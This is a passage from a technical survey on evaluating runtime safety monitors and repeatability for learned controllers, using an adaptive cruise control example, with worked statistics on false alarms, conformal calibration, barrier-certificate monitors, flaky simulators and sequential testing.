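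*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) explains that such monitors use a learned model because a statistical verifier would have to sample new episodes from every state the system passes through. In ACC, simulating the 299 episodes from earlier takes two and a half minutes, while a new state arrives every 0.1 s. Learned monitors are much faster. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for four of them on a two-robot benchmark. A simple regression took 0.003 ms per estimate, and the slowest monitor took 20 ms.

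### Why detecting failures proves nothing by itself

The evaluator runs each monitor silently on the test episodes, so that no intervention hides what the controller would have done, and computes two rates:

missed-failure rate = failing episodes without a timely alarm / all failing episodes

false-alarm rate = safe episodes with an alarm / all safe episodes

A failure's first alarm is timely if its lead time is at least as long as the fallback needs. Only failures that had an alarm have lead times, so a monitor that detects only slow, obvious failures can have an excellent average lead time. The share of all failures with at least 0.5, 1 and 2 s of warning is more informative.

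A detection rate or an accuracy on its own is no evidence that a monitor works. A monitor that always raises an alarm detects every failure, with the longest possible lead time. A monitor that never raises one has no false alarms, and if 0.5% of episodes fail, it is right in 99.5% of them.

A monitor that raises an alarm in a random 30% of episodes has a false-alarm rate of 30% and misses 70% of failures. These two rates add up to 100% for any such random monitor, so a useful monitor's sum must be clearly lower.

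Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, included a random monitor in their benchmark of monitors that used conditions such as weather and brightness to predict whether a camera-based detector had missed an object. A decision tree and a simple Bayesian classifier did no better than the random monitor. In a second test, only missed cars straight ahead counted as errors. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of these errors but needlessly rejected 77% of all images. Random rejection at that rate would have caught about 77% of the errors. The published rates fit a total of only about 13 errors, so the neural network caught just one more than random rejection would have. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose caught none of the errors and needlessly rejected 3% of the images. They emphasise how few images it needlessly rejects, but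 a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been just as safe and rejected none.

### Setting the threshold

Every monitor except the trivial ones has a threshold that trades missed failures against false alarms. The evaluator can set it in four steps.

1. Fix a false-alarm budget. If 1% of safe 5-second episodes may cause an alarm, a car that drives continuously will have about seven false alarms an hour. If the operator tolerates only one in ten hours, the budget is 1 in 7,200 episodes.
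2. Run the monitor silently on safe calibration episodes and record its most alarming output in each. For the short-horizon prediction, this is the lowest projected margin.
3. Sort these values and choose the threshold that uses up the budget. With 999 safe episodes and a budget of 1%, the monitor should raise an alarm when the projected margin falls below the tenth-lowest value.
4. Freeze the threshold and measure both error rates on the test episodes.

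A budget of 1% needs at least 99 safe calibration episodes, and a budget of 1 in 7,200 needs at least 7,199. With fewer, even setting the threshold at the most extreme recorded value would not guarantee that the monitor stays within the budget.

All monitors should have the same false-alarm budget, because otherwise the one with the most false alarms will tend to miss the fewest failures. The ranking may still depend on the budget, so it's useful to plot both error rates for every threshold. Skurka and colleagues do this for monitors that estimate the risk of a violation as a number from 0 to 1, where a threshold of 1 means the monitor never raises an alarm. They also plot an ideal monitor, which they compute from the exact model of the benchmark. The ideal monitor still makes mistakes, because sensor noise can make a dangerous situation look like a safe one. Its error rates therefore show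 how much the other monitors could improve.

On a benchmark where an aircraft lands while vehicles cross the runway, Skurka and colleagues' monitors almost matched the ideal one, while the regression and a neural monitor with conformal calibration were much less accurate. However, the comparison favours Skurka and colleagues' method, because it starts from a model with known states and possible transitions and learns only the probabilities. The other two monitors had no such model. When the researchers withheld some state variables on a toy benchmark based on snakes and ladders, their monitor also sometimes underestimated the risk, though the regression did far worse.

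### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold from the errors on held-out episodes, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the learned predictor is. For each of n calibration episodes, let Sᵢ be the largest amount by which the prediction exceeded the true value at any time step. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The correction q is the score in position

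k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted error probability and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when

prediction − q < 0.

With 1,000 calibration episodes and α = 10%, k is 901. If a new episode resembles the calibration episodes, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that the new score is no larger than the 901st calibration score is therefore at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. If k exceeds n, there are too few calibration episodes for any finite correction to work.

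The calibration episodes and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Retraining the controller can break this condition, as can calibrating in a simulator and then driving on a real road. The condition can also fail when the monitor starts to intervene, because braking leads the car into states it never reached during calibration, when the monitor did not intervene.

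Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all kinds of episode. Cairoli and colleagues point out that accurate predictions in common situations can offset bad ones in rare situations. For example, if ordinary episodes make up 95% of the total, and the correction suffices in 94% of them but in only 14% of the rest, it still suffices in 90% of episodes overall. Their remedy is to calibrate separately for each type of behaviour, such as turning left or going straight, which requires enough calibration episodes of every type.

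The guarantee also does little to limit missed failures. Suppose that 0.5% of ACC episodes fail and α is 10%. The predictions may then be too optimistic in up to 10% of episodes, and every failure could be among them. Even a monitor that never raises an alarm would miss failures in only 0.5% of all episodes, well within the 10%. To limit the share of failures that are missed, the method must be calibrated on failing episodes alone. With 15 of them, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/16, or about 6%.

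Setting the threshold from prediction errors doesn't control the false-alarm rate. The four-step procedure does, but it doesn't control the missed-failure rate. One threshold generally can't meet a target for each rate, so the evaluator should state which target it was chosen to meet.

### Errors per time step and per episode

A small error rate per time step can become a large one per episode. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each time step, independent of the other steps, about 39% of safe 50-step episodes will contain at least one. Errors usually cluster, which lowers this figure by an amount that can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

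Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, calibrated the same monitors for both the per-time-step and the per-episode guarantee. The monitors infer quantities such as the clearance ahead from small overhead images alone. From these quantities they compute a lower bound on the robustness of requirements about the recent past, and they certify a time step as safe if the bound is not negative. With α set to 10% for both guarantees, Hoxha and colleagues used the error at one random time in each calibration episode for the per-time-step guarantee and the largest error in each episode, as in the formula above, for the per-episode guarantee.

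One test used 567 recorded traffic scenes of 8.8 s each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 further scenes for calibration. The "rolling" monitor estimates the current clearance and stores earlier estimates, while the "semantic" monitor directly estimates the worst value over the whole time window. The results below are for the requirement that the clearance ahead was sufficient throughout the last 0.4 s, which was met at almost every time step.

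| Guarantee | Semantic: correction | Semantic: certified safe | Rolling: correction | Rolling: certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a random time step | 0.82 | 96.9% | 1.64 | 91.0% |
| Throughout an episode | 6.36 | 64.1% | 4.27 | 75.4% |

The stronger guarantee made the corrections several times larger and reversed the ranking of the two monitors. If a car braked whenever its monitor could not certify safety, the semantic monitor would have caused needless braking in 3% of time steps under the weaker guarantee and 36% under the stronger one. Three stricter requirements were all met in 34% of time steps, but neither monitor could certify any step under the episode guarantee, so both would have raised an alarm at every step.

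The weaker guarantee allowed serious errors. On one requirement, which was violated in 4% of time steps, the semantic monitor certified 32% of the violating steps as safe. Hoxha and colleagues report that the overall 90% guarantee still held, which is possible because violations were rare. With the episode guarantee, the monitor certified none of the violating steps as safe.

For ACC, the episode guarantee is the one that matches the claim, because a single violation makes the whole episode a failure.

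### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Missed failures and false alarms describe the alarms, but not what the system does after them. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics for the consequences. Let S be a safety score for an episode and M a score for how well the system did its job. Then, averaged over all test episodes,

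safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect component) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

The perfect component is an error-free version of the one under test, in this case the learned controller.

For ACC, S can be 1 if the episode is safe and 0 otherwise. M can be 1 if the car completes the episode safely without the fallback and 0 otherwise. The earlier example had 3,000 episodes with 15 failures. The monitor warned of 13 failures in time, missed two and raised 87 false alarms. Suppose that in paired reruns the fallback prevents 11 of the 13 failures, but its braking causes a new failure in one of the 87 false alarms. The monitored system then has five failures, made up of two that the monitor missed, two that the fallback did not prevent and one that it caused.

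| Monitor | Missed-failure rate | False-alarm rate | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50% | 0 |
| Always alarm | 0% | 100% | 0.50% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Example monitor | 13% | 2.9% | 0.33% | 0.17% | 2.9% |

The always-alarm row assumes that stopping at the very start is always safe.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, here 0.5%, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same episodes. Readers can use this to check published tables quickly. In Salvi and colleagues' results, the sum ranges from 0.40 to 0.47 for monitors of the same detector, so they probably didn't calculate all the rows from the same images.

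Guerin and colleagues show how much the choice of metric matters. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars and a camera-based detector has to trigger the brakes. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly suddenly. Over 53 runs with different image faults, the monitor looked good when scored on individual images, catching about three quarters of the detector's errors and needlessly rejecting only 6.5% of images. In the closed loop, however, it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and availability fell by 80%.

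The drop was large because any alarm ended the drive. If false alarms came independently in 6.5% of images, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 images in a run, and the car would stand still for the rest. A fallback that slowed the car for a second and then returned control would have caused a much smaller drop with the same alarms.

A false alarm can also make the system less safe. In another of their experiments, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and it parachuted down wherever it was if the monitor rejected every candidate. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual sites but only about a third when scored on where the drone would land, partly because it sometimes rejected the only good site.

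### Combined monitors on runway images

Combining monitors can catch more errors, but it also produces more false alarms. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors and their combinations on a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the planned limits. The second rejects images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. The third compares the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

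The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. With all three monitors, the safety gain was 0.097 and the availability cost 0.311, so the monitors rejected about half of the images the network got wrong and nearly 40% of those it got right. Dario and colleagues consider the availability of such systems still too low for safety-critical use.

The comparison with random rejection makes the result look even weaker. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

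| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Errors caught by random rejection at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 20.5% |
| Unusual images | 19.1% | 20% | 19.1% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 10.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 40.8% |

Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance. This may be a slightly unfair test of the other monitors, which are meant to reject conditions the network wasn't designed for, whether or not the network makes an error.

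In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With the strongest Gaussian noise, the monitor for unusual images had a safety gain of 0.816, a residual hazard of zero and an availability cost of 0.184. The safety gain and availability cost add up to 1, which means that the monitor eliminated the hazard by rejecting every image, and a monitor that always raises an alarm would have had the same scores.

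### Monitors that contain a statistical test

Some monitors run a statistical test or a small proof while the system operates, such as the monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A barrier certificate for a system with randomness is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B. When B is learned from data, the last condition may be false, or may become false when the environment changes.

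The monitor tests this condition by betting against it. It starts with a score of 1 and after every step multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (change in B),

where it chooses the stake λ before it sees the change. For example, if B rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and λ is 4, the score grows by a factor of 1.2. While the certificate is valid, the score isn't expected to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to at most α. An alarm at a score of 20 thus has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% for the whole episode, however often the monitor checks, and no calibration episodes are needed.

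Under this guarantee, an alarm is false only if the certificate is valid, regardless of whether the episode is safe. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made a valid certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs, yet the system never left the safe set. These alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but they would all count as false if the monitor were used to warn of safety violations.

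Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In 180 runs, they injected faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant push. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs. When an alarm stopped the arm, it left the workspace in only 19. In some of these, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm. The average computing time was 0.43 ms per step.

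The stop only reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10, but the faults had already ruined most of the runs, so few tasks would have been completed anyway. The monitor raised alarms in 137 of the 180 faulty runs, including at least 54 of the 97 in which the arm would have stayed inside the workspace without a stop. Stopping a random 76% of the faulty runs at the start would have prevented about as many exits from the workspace. The monitor did distinguish faulty runs from normal ones well, since it raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

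These results also came from a setting that makes early alarms easier by raising the limit on the false-alarm probability from 10% to about 27%. With the standard setting, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

### Monitors that contain a proof

The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* computes a reachable set for a short horizon. If this set overlaps the unsafe states, the monitor tries to prove that the certificate's conditions hold along the nearby part of the certificate's boundary around the safe states. If the proof fails, the monitor raises an alarm.

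Suppose observations arrive every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds. For the verdict to be sound, each check must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds, because the system keeps moving during the calculation.

The experiment simulated a satellite approaching another one, with 323 runs from random starting points. On two small certificates that a formal tool had already proved, the monitor raised no alarms. On a larger one, for which the formal tool had found no answer after two hours, the monitor raised alarms in 5 runs with a 4 s horizon and in 164 runs with a 20 s horizon. The average check took less than 16 ms, well within the control interval of 0.1 s. However, soundness requires every check to finish in time, so the slowest check time would have been more useful. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 164 runs would have become unsafe, so the false-alarm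 rate on the safety claim is unknown.

### How to classify hybrid monitors

A hybrid method belongs in the table that matches the claim its output supports, regardless of the technique it uses. Both of these monitors evaluate the current run, so they belong with the other monitors and should be scored on missed failures, false alarms and lead time. An extra column can list what each one guarantees.

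| Monitor | What it guarantees | What the test still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal predictor | Predictions are rarely too optimistic, if new episodes resemble the calibration episodes | Missed failures and false alarms |
| Statistical test of a certificate | Few alarms while the certificate is valid | Missed failures, and alarms in safe episodes |
| Short-horizon proof | Without an alarm, the certificate's conditions hold on the path just ahead, if the model is right and the check is fast enough | False alarms, and whether the fallback acts in time |

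If the designer also proves before deployment that the certificate holds for every state, that proof gets a separate entry among the formal tools, including its computing time. The monitor's entry should then include only what the monitor adds at runtime.

Some groups also use a monitor to improve the controller. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025) retrain both the controller and its certificate on the violations that a monitor finds. This produces a new controller, so every method in the comparison has to be applied again. Cao and colleagues used their robot data in a similar way, and the arm then left its workspace in only one of the 180 runs. They tested the corrected controller from the same starting states as before, so the improvement may be smaller in new situations.

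### Is a monitor an assurance method at all?

One can object that a monitor doesn't belong in such a comparison. Assurance means giving good reasons, before a system goes into service, to believe that it will be safe enough, while a monitor detects trouble only once the system is running. A smoke detector doesn't make a building fireproof, so it would be odd to compare one with a fireproof wall.

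This objection is right about a monitor that only raises alarms. But a monitor connected to a fallback changes what the system does, and the combination can be tested before deployment like any other controller. Its failure rate has three parts:

failures without a timely alarm + failures that the fallback doesn't prevent + failures that the fallback causes.

In the ACC example, these were 2, 2 and 1 out of 3,000 episodes. Five failures in total are few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the monitored system will fail in less than 0.4% of future episodes, compared with 0.8% for the controller alone. A statistical verifier tests the same form of claim.

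A defender of the objection could answer that the assurance then comes from the sampling, not the monitor. That seems correct, and it affects how the comparison should assign credit. The monitor and fallback change the design, and the 3,000 simulated episodes are the evidence that the change works, so the resources used to run them have to count towards the monitor's total. As with any bound from sampling, the 0.4% holds only for the sampled distribution.

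Sampling can't establish the worst-case claim for the monitored system. That requires a proof that the alarm always comes in time and that the fallback is safe from every state in which an alarm can occur. Such a proof can be much easier than one about a large network, because the fallback can be very simple. But the proof fails if the system can start too close to the limit or suddenly end up there. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* acknowledges that a fallback may then be too slow, and no improvement to the monitor would help.

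## Repeating runs when outcomes depend on chance

In the ACC example, the car with a monitor and fallback failed in 5 of 3,000 episodes. If the evaluator repeated the experiment on the same car with new random seeds, one to nine failures would not be surprising. A comparison therefore has to show that its result would hold if the experiment were repeated. "Repeatable" can refer to several different properties, and an experiment can have one without the others.

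### What "repeatable" can mean

Identical output means the same code, run again on the same machine with the same seed, gives the same result to the last digit. Repeatability on another machine means somebody else can run the code and get the same verdicts. Stochastic repeatability means runs with fresh seeds agree within the stated uncertainty. A simulator with a fixed seed may produce five failures every time, but that is no evidence of how many another seed would produce.

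| Method | Identical output | Same verdicts on another machine | Agreement across fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Needed to replay alarms from a log | Needed on the car's own processor | Needed for its error rates |
| Statistical verifier | Useful for rerunning a failed episode | Needed to rule out a faulty installation | Essential |
| Formal tool | Useful for finding bugs | Essential | Needed only if the tool makes random choices |

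A deterministic proof tool still has to work on other machines, because its verdict can depend on the computer's speed. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 s to verify the quadrotor, so with a one-hour limit, it would time out on a computer 4% slower. Different libraries may also round differently and make a proof with little margin fail. A proof is also hard for others to check if they can't reproduce it.

ARCH-COMP tests this by running the tools in containers on a shared server. Ladner reports that all five tools in the neural-control category passed in 2025. No tools took part from the falsification or stochastic-model categories, where chance matters most. Even if they had passed, that would not have shown whether their results would be similar with fresh seeds.

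Even many reruns on one machine can miss variation that occurs elsewhere. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) used new hardware to rerun 137 software tests known to be "flaky", meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail although the code stays the same. Simply rerunning them 100 times exposed only 49 as flaky. Adding a technique that puts the computer under stress raised the total to 62.

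### Where chance enters

| Source of chance | Example in ACC | How to sample it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Retraining produces a network with other weights | Train several controllers |
| Initial state | The lead car starts somewhere between 90 and 110 m | Draw new starting points |
| Disturbance | The radar reading is slightly wrong | Keep the starting point and draw new noise |
| Simulator timing | Two parts of the simulator finish in a different order | Rerun with every seed unchanged |
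| The method's own sampling | A falsification tool tries other inputs first | Rerun the tool on the same controller |
| Language model | The same prompt gets a different answer | Repeat the query |

An evaluator who varies only one source of randomness learns nothing about the others. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives an example in which the simulator is deterministic but the system under test assigns elevators with a randomised search. Rerunning the simulator with a fixed seed for that search would make the system look perfectly stable.

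A language model's randomness is harder to control than that of an ordinary random-number generator. Khandait and colleagues call the part of GLLMPro that proposes test inputs "inherently nondeterministic". Its developers used a specific dated version of GPT-5 and asked for up to eight inputs per query, but fixing the simulator's seed doesn't make the model's answers repeatable. If they log every proposal, other people can rerun the simulations. Repeating the search requires access to the same version of GPT-5, which the provider may withdraw. All ten trials used the same language model, so they measure how much its answers vary but not how well another model would do.

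Some of this variation comes from runs that end without a result. *ARIA* (2026) describes a language-model-based tester that operates a car's infotainment system to look for bugs. The tester ran each of six scenarios five times, and 25 of the 30 runs matched the most common result for their scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error without a verdict, especially in scenarios with many steps.

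### One trained controller or many

Testing one network more thoroughly gives no information about the other networks that the same training procedure could have produced. Suppose that nine out of ten trained ACC controllers never fail and the tenth fails in 5% of episodes, so the average failure rate is 0.5%. An evaluator who trains one controller and runs 3,000 episodes has a 90% chance of getting a controller that never fails and reporting, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.1%. That bound is correct for the tested network, but it is well below the training procedure's average failure rate.

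The remedy is a nested design, in which the evaluator trains k controllers and runs m episodes with each. The variance of the estimated average failure rate is then

B / k + W / (k × m),

where B is the variance of the true failure rate between controllers and W is the average variance from one episode to the next for a single controller. More episodes shrink only the second term. For the same 3,000 episodes in total, the example gives:

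| Controllers | Episodes each | Chance of including a bad controller | Standard error of the average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 10% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 10 | 300 | 65% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 30 | 100 | 96% | 0.3 percentage points |

Training 30 controllers may take far more computation than running 3,000 simulations, and it's unnecessary if the claim is about the one trained network that will go into the car. But if the claim is that a monitor design works for controllers trained in a certain way, the controllers are the sample, and the monitor has to be recalibrated for each one.

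In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested three checkpoints (saved versions of a trained network) of the driving system PlanT 2.0. One checkpoint stopped in front of a corridor too narrow to pass in 3 of 12 runs, while the other two never stopped in 12 runs each. This difference could easily be due to chance, so 12 runs per checkpoint are too few to show whether the checkpoints really differ. A nested design therefore also needs enough episodes per controller.

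### Different verdicts on identical inputs

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that fixing the seed in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, does not guarantee that an episode will repeat exactly, though testers often assume that it does. Two later studies, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) and *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), ran every test ten times to measure how often the results change. For the study by Amini and colleagues, the table lists the requirement whose results changed most often in each set-up.

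| Study | Simulator and driving system | Tests | What differed between runs | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | Number of violations | 43.6% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, small neural network | 1,000 | Number of violations | 0.3% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | Pass or fail, lane keeping | 40% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | Pass or fail, distance to fixed objects | 16% |
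| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | Pass or fail, distance to other cars | 6% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | Pass or fail, distance to other cars | 74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, single-lane road | 1,000 | Pass or fail, lane keeping | 1% |

The 43.6% can include scenarios whose verdict never changed, because a car that hits two vehicles in one run and three in the next counts as varying even though it fails both times. But ten reruns can also miss rare changes. A scenario that turns out differently in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of giving the same result in all ten.

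Osikowicz and colleagues also checked when two runs of the same scenario first diverged. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, one of the first three observations differed, so they mainly suspect the simulator's scenario setup. They report that the similarity between runs fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds. That figure is a product of about 480 separate similarities, which would average 99.5% each, so the runs differed less than it suggests. Small differences can still matter. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car cut in ahead of the test car in one run and fell behind it in another, and ten runs produced six different outcomes.

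Bulat and colleagues saw a different pattern in CARLA. Five runs with the same scenario and seed produced two driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2, but the runs matched exactly until a collision. All five would have failed under a specification like the one for ACC, where a single violation means failure. Isaac Sim, which they used for warehouse simulation, gave bit-identical results, so repeated runs varied only because of the robot's controller.

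Results can also vary between runs for reasons outside the physics. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated one simulation 30 times and got varying results even without sensor noise. It attributes this to programs that run side by side without waiting for one another, and to a nondeterministic solver in the car's motion controller. Changing the simulator can affect results even more. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system reached its destination in all three simulators but failed the test in two of them, a difference that repeated runs in one simulator would not have revealed.

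Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests whose results varied and found only one with physically impossible behaviour, in which the streets disappeared. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning around, and the other 28 showed normal driving with small differences. Discarding all 40 would remove many close calls, which are the most important cases to include in a safety test.

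Counting a test as failed if any of its ten runs fails creates the opposite problem. In BeamNG, this raised the number of tests with a lane-keeping failure from 240 to 669 out of 1,000. The method is useful for finding failures but overstates how often they occur, since a test that fails in 7% of runs has a 52% chance of failing at least once in ten. Some of the published counts also look wrong. For CARLA's built-in driver, 645 tests broke the rule on distance to other cars at least once in ten runs, but none did in single runs. In the earlier experiment with the same random test generator, only 66 of 1,000 tests gave different verdicts on this rule between runs, so most of the 645 should have failed every time.

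A statistical verifier can avoid both problems by running each randomly drawn episode once and counting failures per run. The simulator's variation then becomes part of the failure rate. To measure that variation, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run.

### Paired runs

When two systems face the same starting points and disturbances, a difficult episode is difficult for both, and much of the chance variation cancels out. In the ACC example, the evaluator ran 3,000 episodes with and without the monitor and fallback, using the same seeds:

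| | Safe with fallback | Violation with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without fallback | 2,984 | 1 |
| Violation without fallback | 11 | 4 |

McNemar's test uses only the 12 pairs in which the outcome changed. If the fallback made no difference to the failure rate, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 is

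2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² = 0.006.

If the 15 and 5 failures had come from separate sets of 3,000 episodes, the corresponding figure would be 0.04. Matching the paired design's precision would take about 5,000 episodes in each set.

Even with paired runs, a comparison needs enough failures. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least six pairs have differing outcomes, all in the same direction. If one monitor misses two of the 15 failures and another misses the same two plus three more, the p-value is 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

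The evaluator should also use the same seeds for every monitor and every version of the controller in the comparison. A formal tool doesn't use seeds, but the evaluator can test the reachable set it computes against the shared episodes. If a statistical verifier and a monitor use the same episodes, an unlucky draw affects both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Pairing fails when an intervention shifts the simulator's later random draws. For example, consider a dummy fallback that reads one extra random number after an alarm and does nothing else. If each of the 100 episodes with an alarm has a 13% chance of ending in a violation, depending on the noise after the alarm, the dummy would appear to prevent about 11 failures and cause about 11 others. McNemar's test would still correctly show no overall effect, but it would be wrong to count the 11 as failures prevented by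 the fallback.

Using a separate random-number generator for each source of chance prevents this, unless the simulator is itself nondeterministic. The evaluator can check for this nondeterminism by running the unmonitored controller twice from the same seeds and counting the pairs that differ. If the count is close to what different seeds would give, pairing adds nothing in that simulator.

### Are ten trials enough?

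ARCH-COMP's falsification category requires ten trials for each requirement because most of the search methods involve chance. The benchmark model stays the same across trials, so they measure only how reliably a tool finds a violation in that model.

One requirement is that a car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 s. With the prescribed input format, GLLMPro and CRLFal found a violation in all ten trials, ForeSee in eight, ConBO-LS in five and uniform random sampling in none. For any two of these tools, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both had the same success rate, given their combined number of successes.

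| Successes out of ten | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 10 against 8 | 0.47 |
| 10 against 5 | 0.03 |
| 8 against 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 against 0 | 0.00001 |

The results don't show that GLLMPro is more reliable than ForeSee on this requirement. They are some evidence that it is more reliable than ConBO-LS, which had to share its simulation budget among several requirements. But the p-value of 0.03 should be treated with caution, because seven methods form 21 pairs, and testing them all at a 5% threshold could produce about one false difference.

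A tool that succeeds in ten out of ten trials may still fail sometimes. With a true success rate of 69%, it would succeed in all ten trials 2.5% of the time, which makes 69% the lower end of the usual 95% interval. If one tool always succeeds and another succeeds 80% of the time, comparing them over ten trials each would give a p-value below 0.05 only 3% of the time. With 40 trials each, this rises to 84%.

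Tools with the same success count can differ in how many simulations they need. On the speed requirement, GLLMPro succeeded with its first simulation in every trial, whereas CRLFal needed 31 on average. GPT-5 may have proposed full throttle, which would be an obvious first guess given the meaning of "throttle".

The ten-trial rule is therefore adequate for telling a tool that nearly always succeeds from one that rarely does, but it can't reliably detect rare controller failures. A controller that fails in 0.5% of episodes has a 95% chance of completing ten episodes without a failure.

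### Stopping early

Evaluators can save time by stopping as soon as the result looks clear, but this can raise the chance of error. Suppose a tool has a true success rate of 50%. In ten trials, it has a 5.5% chance of reaching at least 80%. If the evaluator checks after five trials, stops if at least four have succeeded and otherwise continues to ten, the chance of reporting at least 80% rises to almost 20%. Repeated significance tests have the same problem. When there is no real difference, an evaluator who tests the data at five evenly spaced points, with a 5% threshold each time, will still find one in about 14% of experiments.

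Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly without this inflation. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP, which compares the success rates of two robot controllers. The evaluator fixes the permitted error probability and the maximum number of trials in advance. STEP computes whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials, so with a 5% error limit and at most 50 trials, it allows 0.1 percentage points per trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues also tried an ordinary test designed for a fixed number of trials, and it exceeded its error limit when they applied it after every trial.

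| Task | Success rates | Trials available per side | Permitted error | Trials STEP needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 5% | 19 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 1% | 131 |
| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 1% | 225 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | 5% | No decision |

The carrot task compared one controller in two settings, and the other tasks compared two controllers. A gap of nine percentage points was too small to confirm with 100 trials on each side, so it was correct to end without a decision. For the towel task, raising the maximum number of trials from 50 to 500 increased the number needed only from 19 to 23.

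Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that a robot completes. Their test, N-SCORE, uses the same betting principle as the certificate monitor of Cao and colleagues. After each pair of trials, it multiplies its value by

1 + stake × (new controller's score − old controller's score),

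and at a permitted error of 5%, it declares the new controller better once the value reaches 20. If the new controller always scored 0.9, the old one always scored 0.4 and the stake stayed at 0.5, this would take 14 pairs. In their experiments, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that only record success or failure.

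For ACC, each episode's robustness, rescaled to between 0 and 1, could serve as the graded score. But N-SCORE compares averages, and a controller with a better average can be less safe. Suppose one controller always keeps 5 m more than the required distance, while another keeps 20 m more in 99% of episodes and falls 1 m short in the rest. The second has a much higher average robustness, so N-SCORE would rank it higher, even though it fails in 1% of episodes and the first never fails. A claim about failures therefore requires a test that counts them, although such a test takes more episodes.

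## Estimating and reporting failure rates

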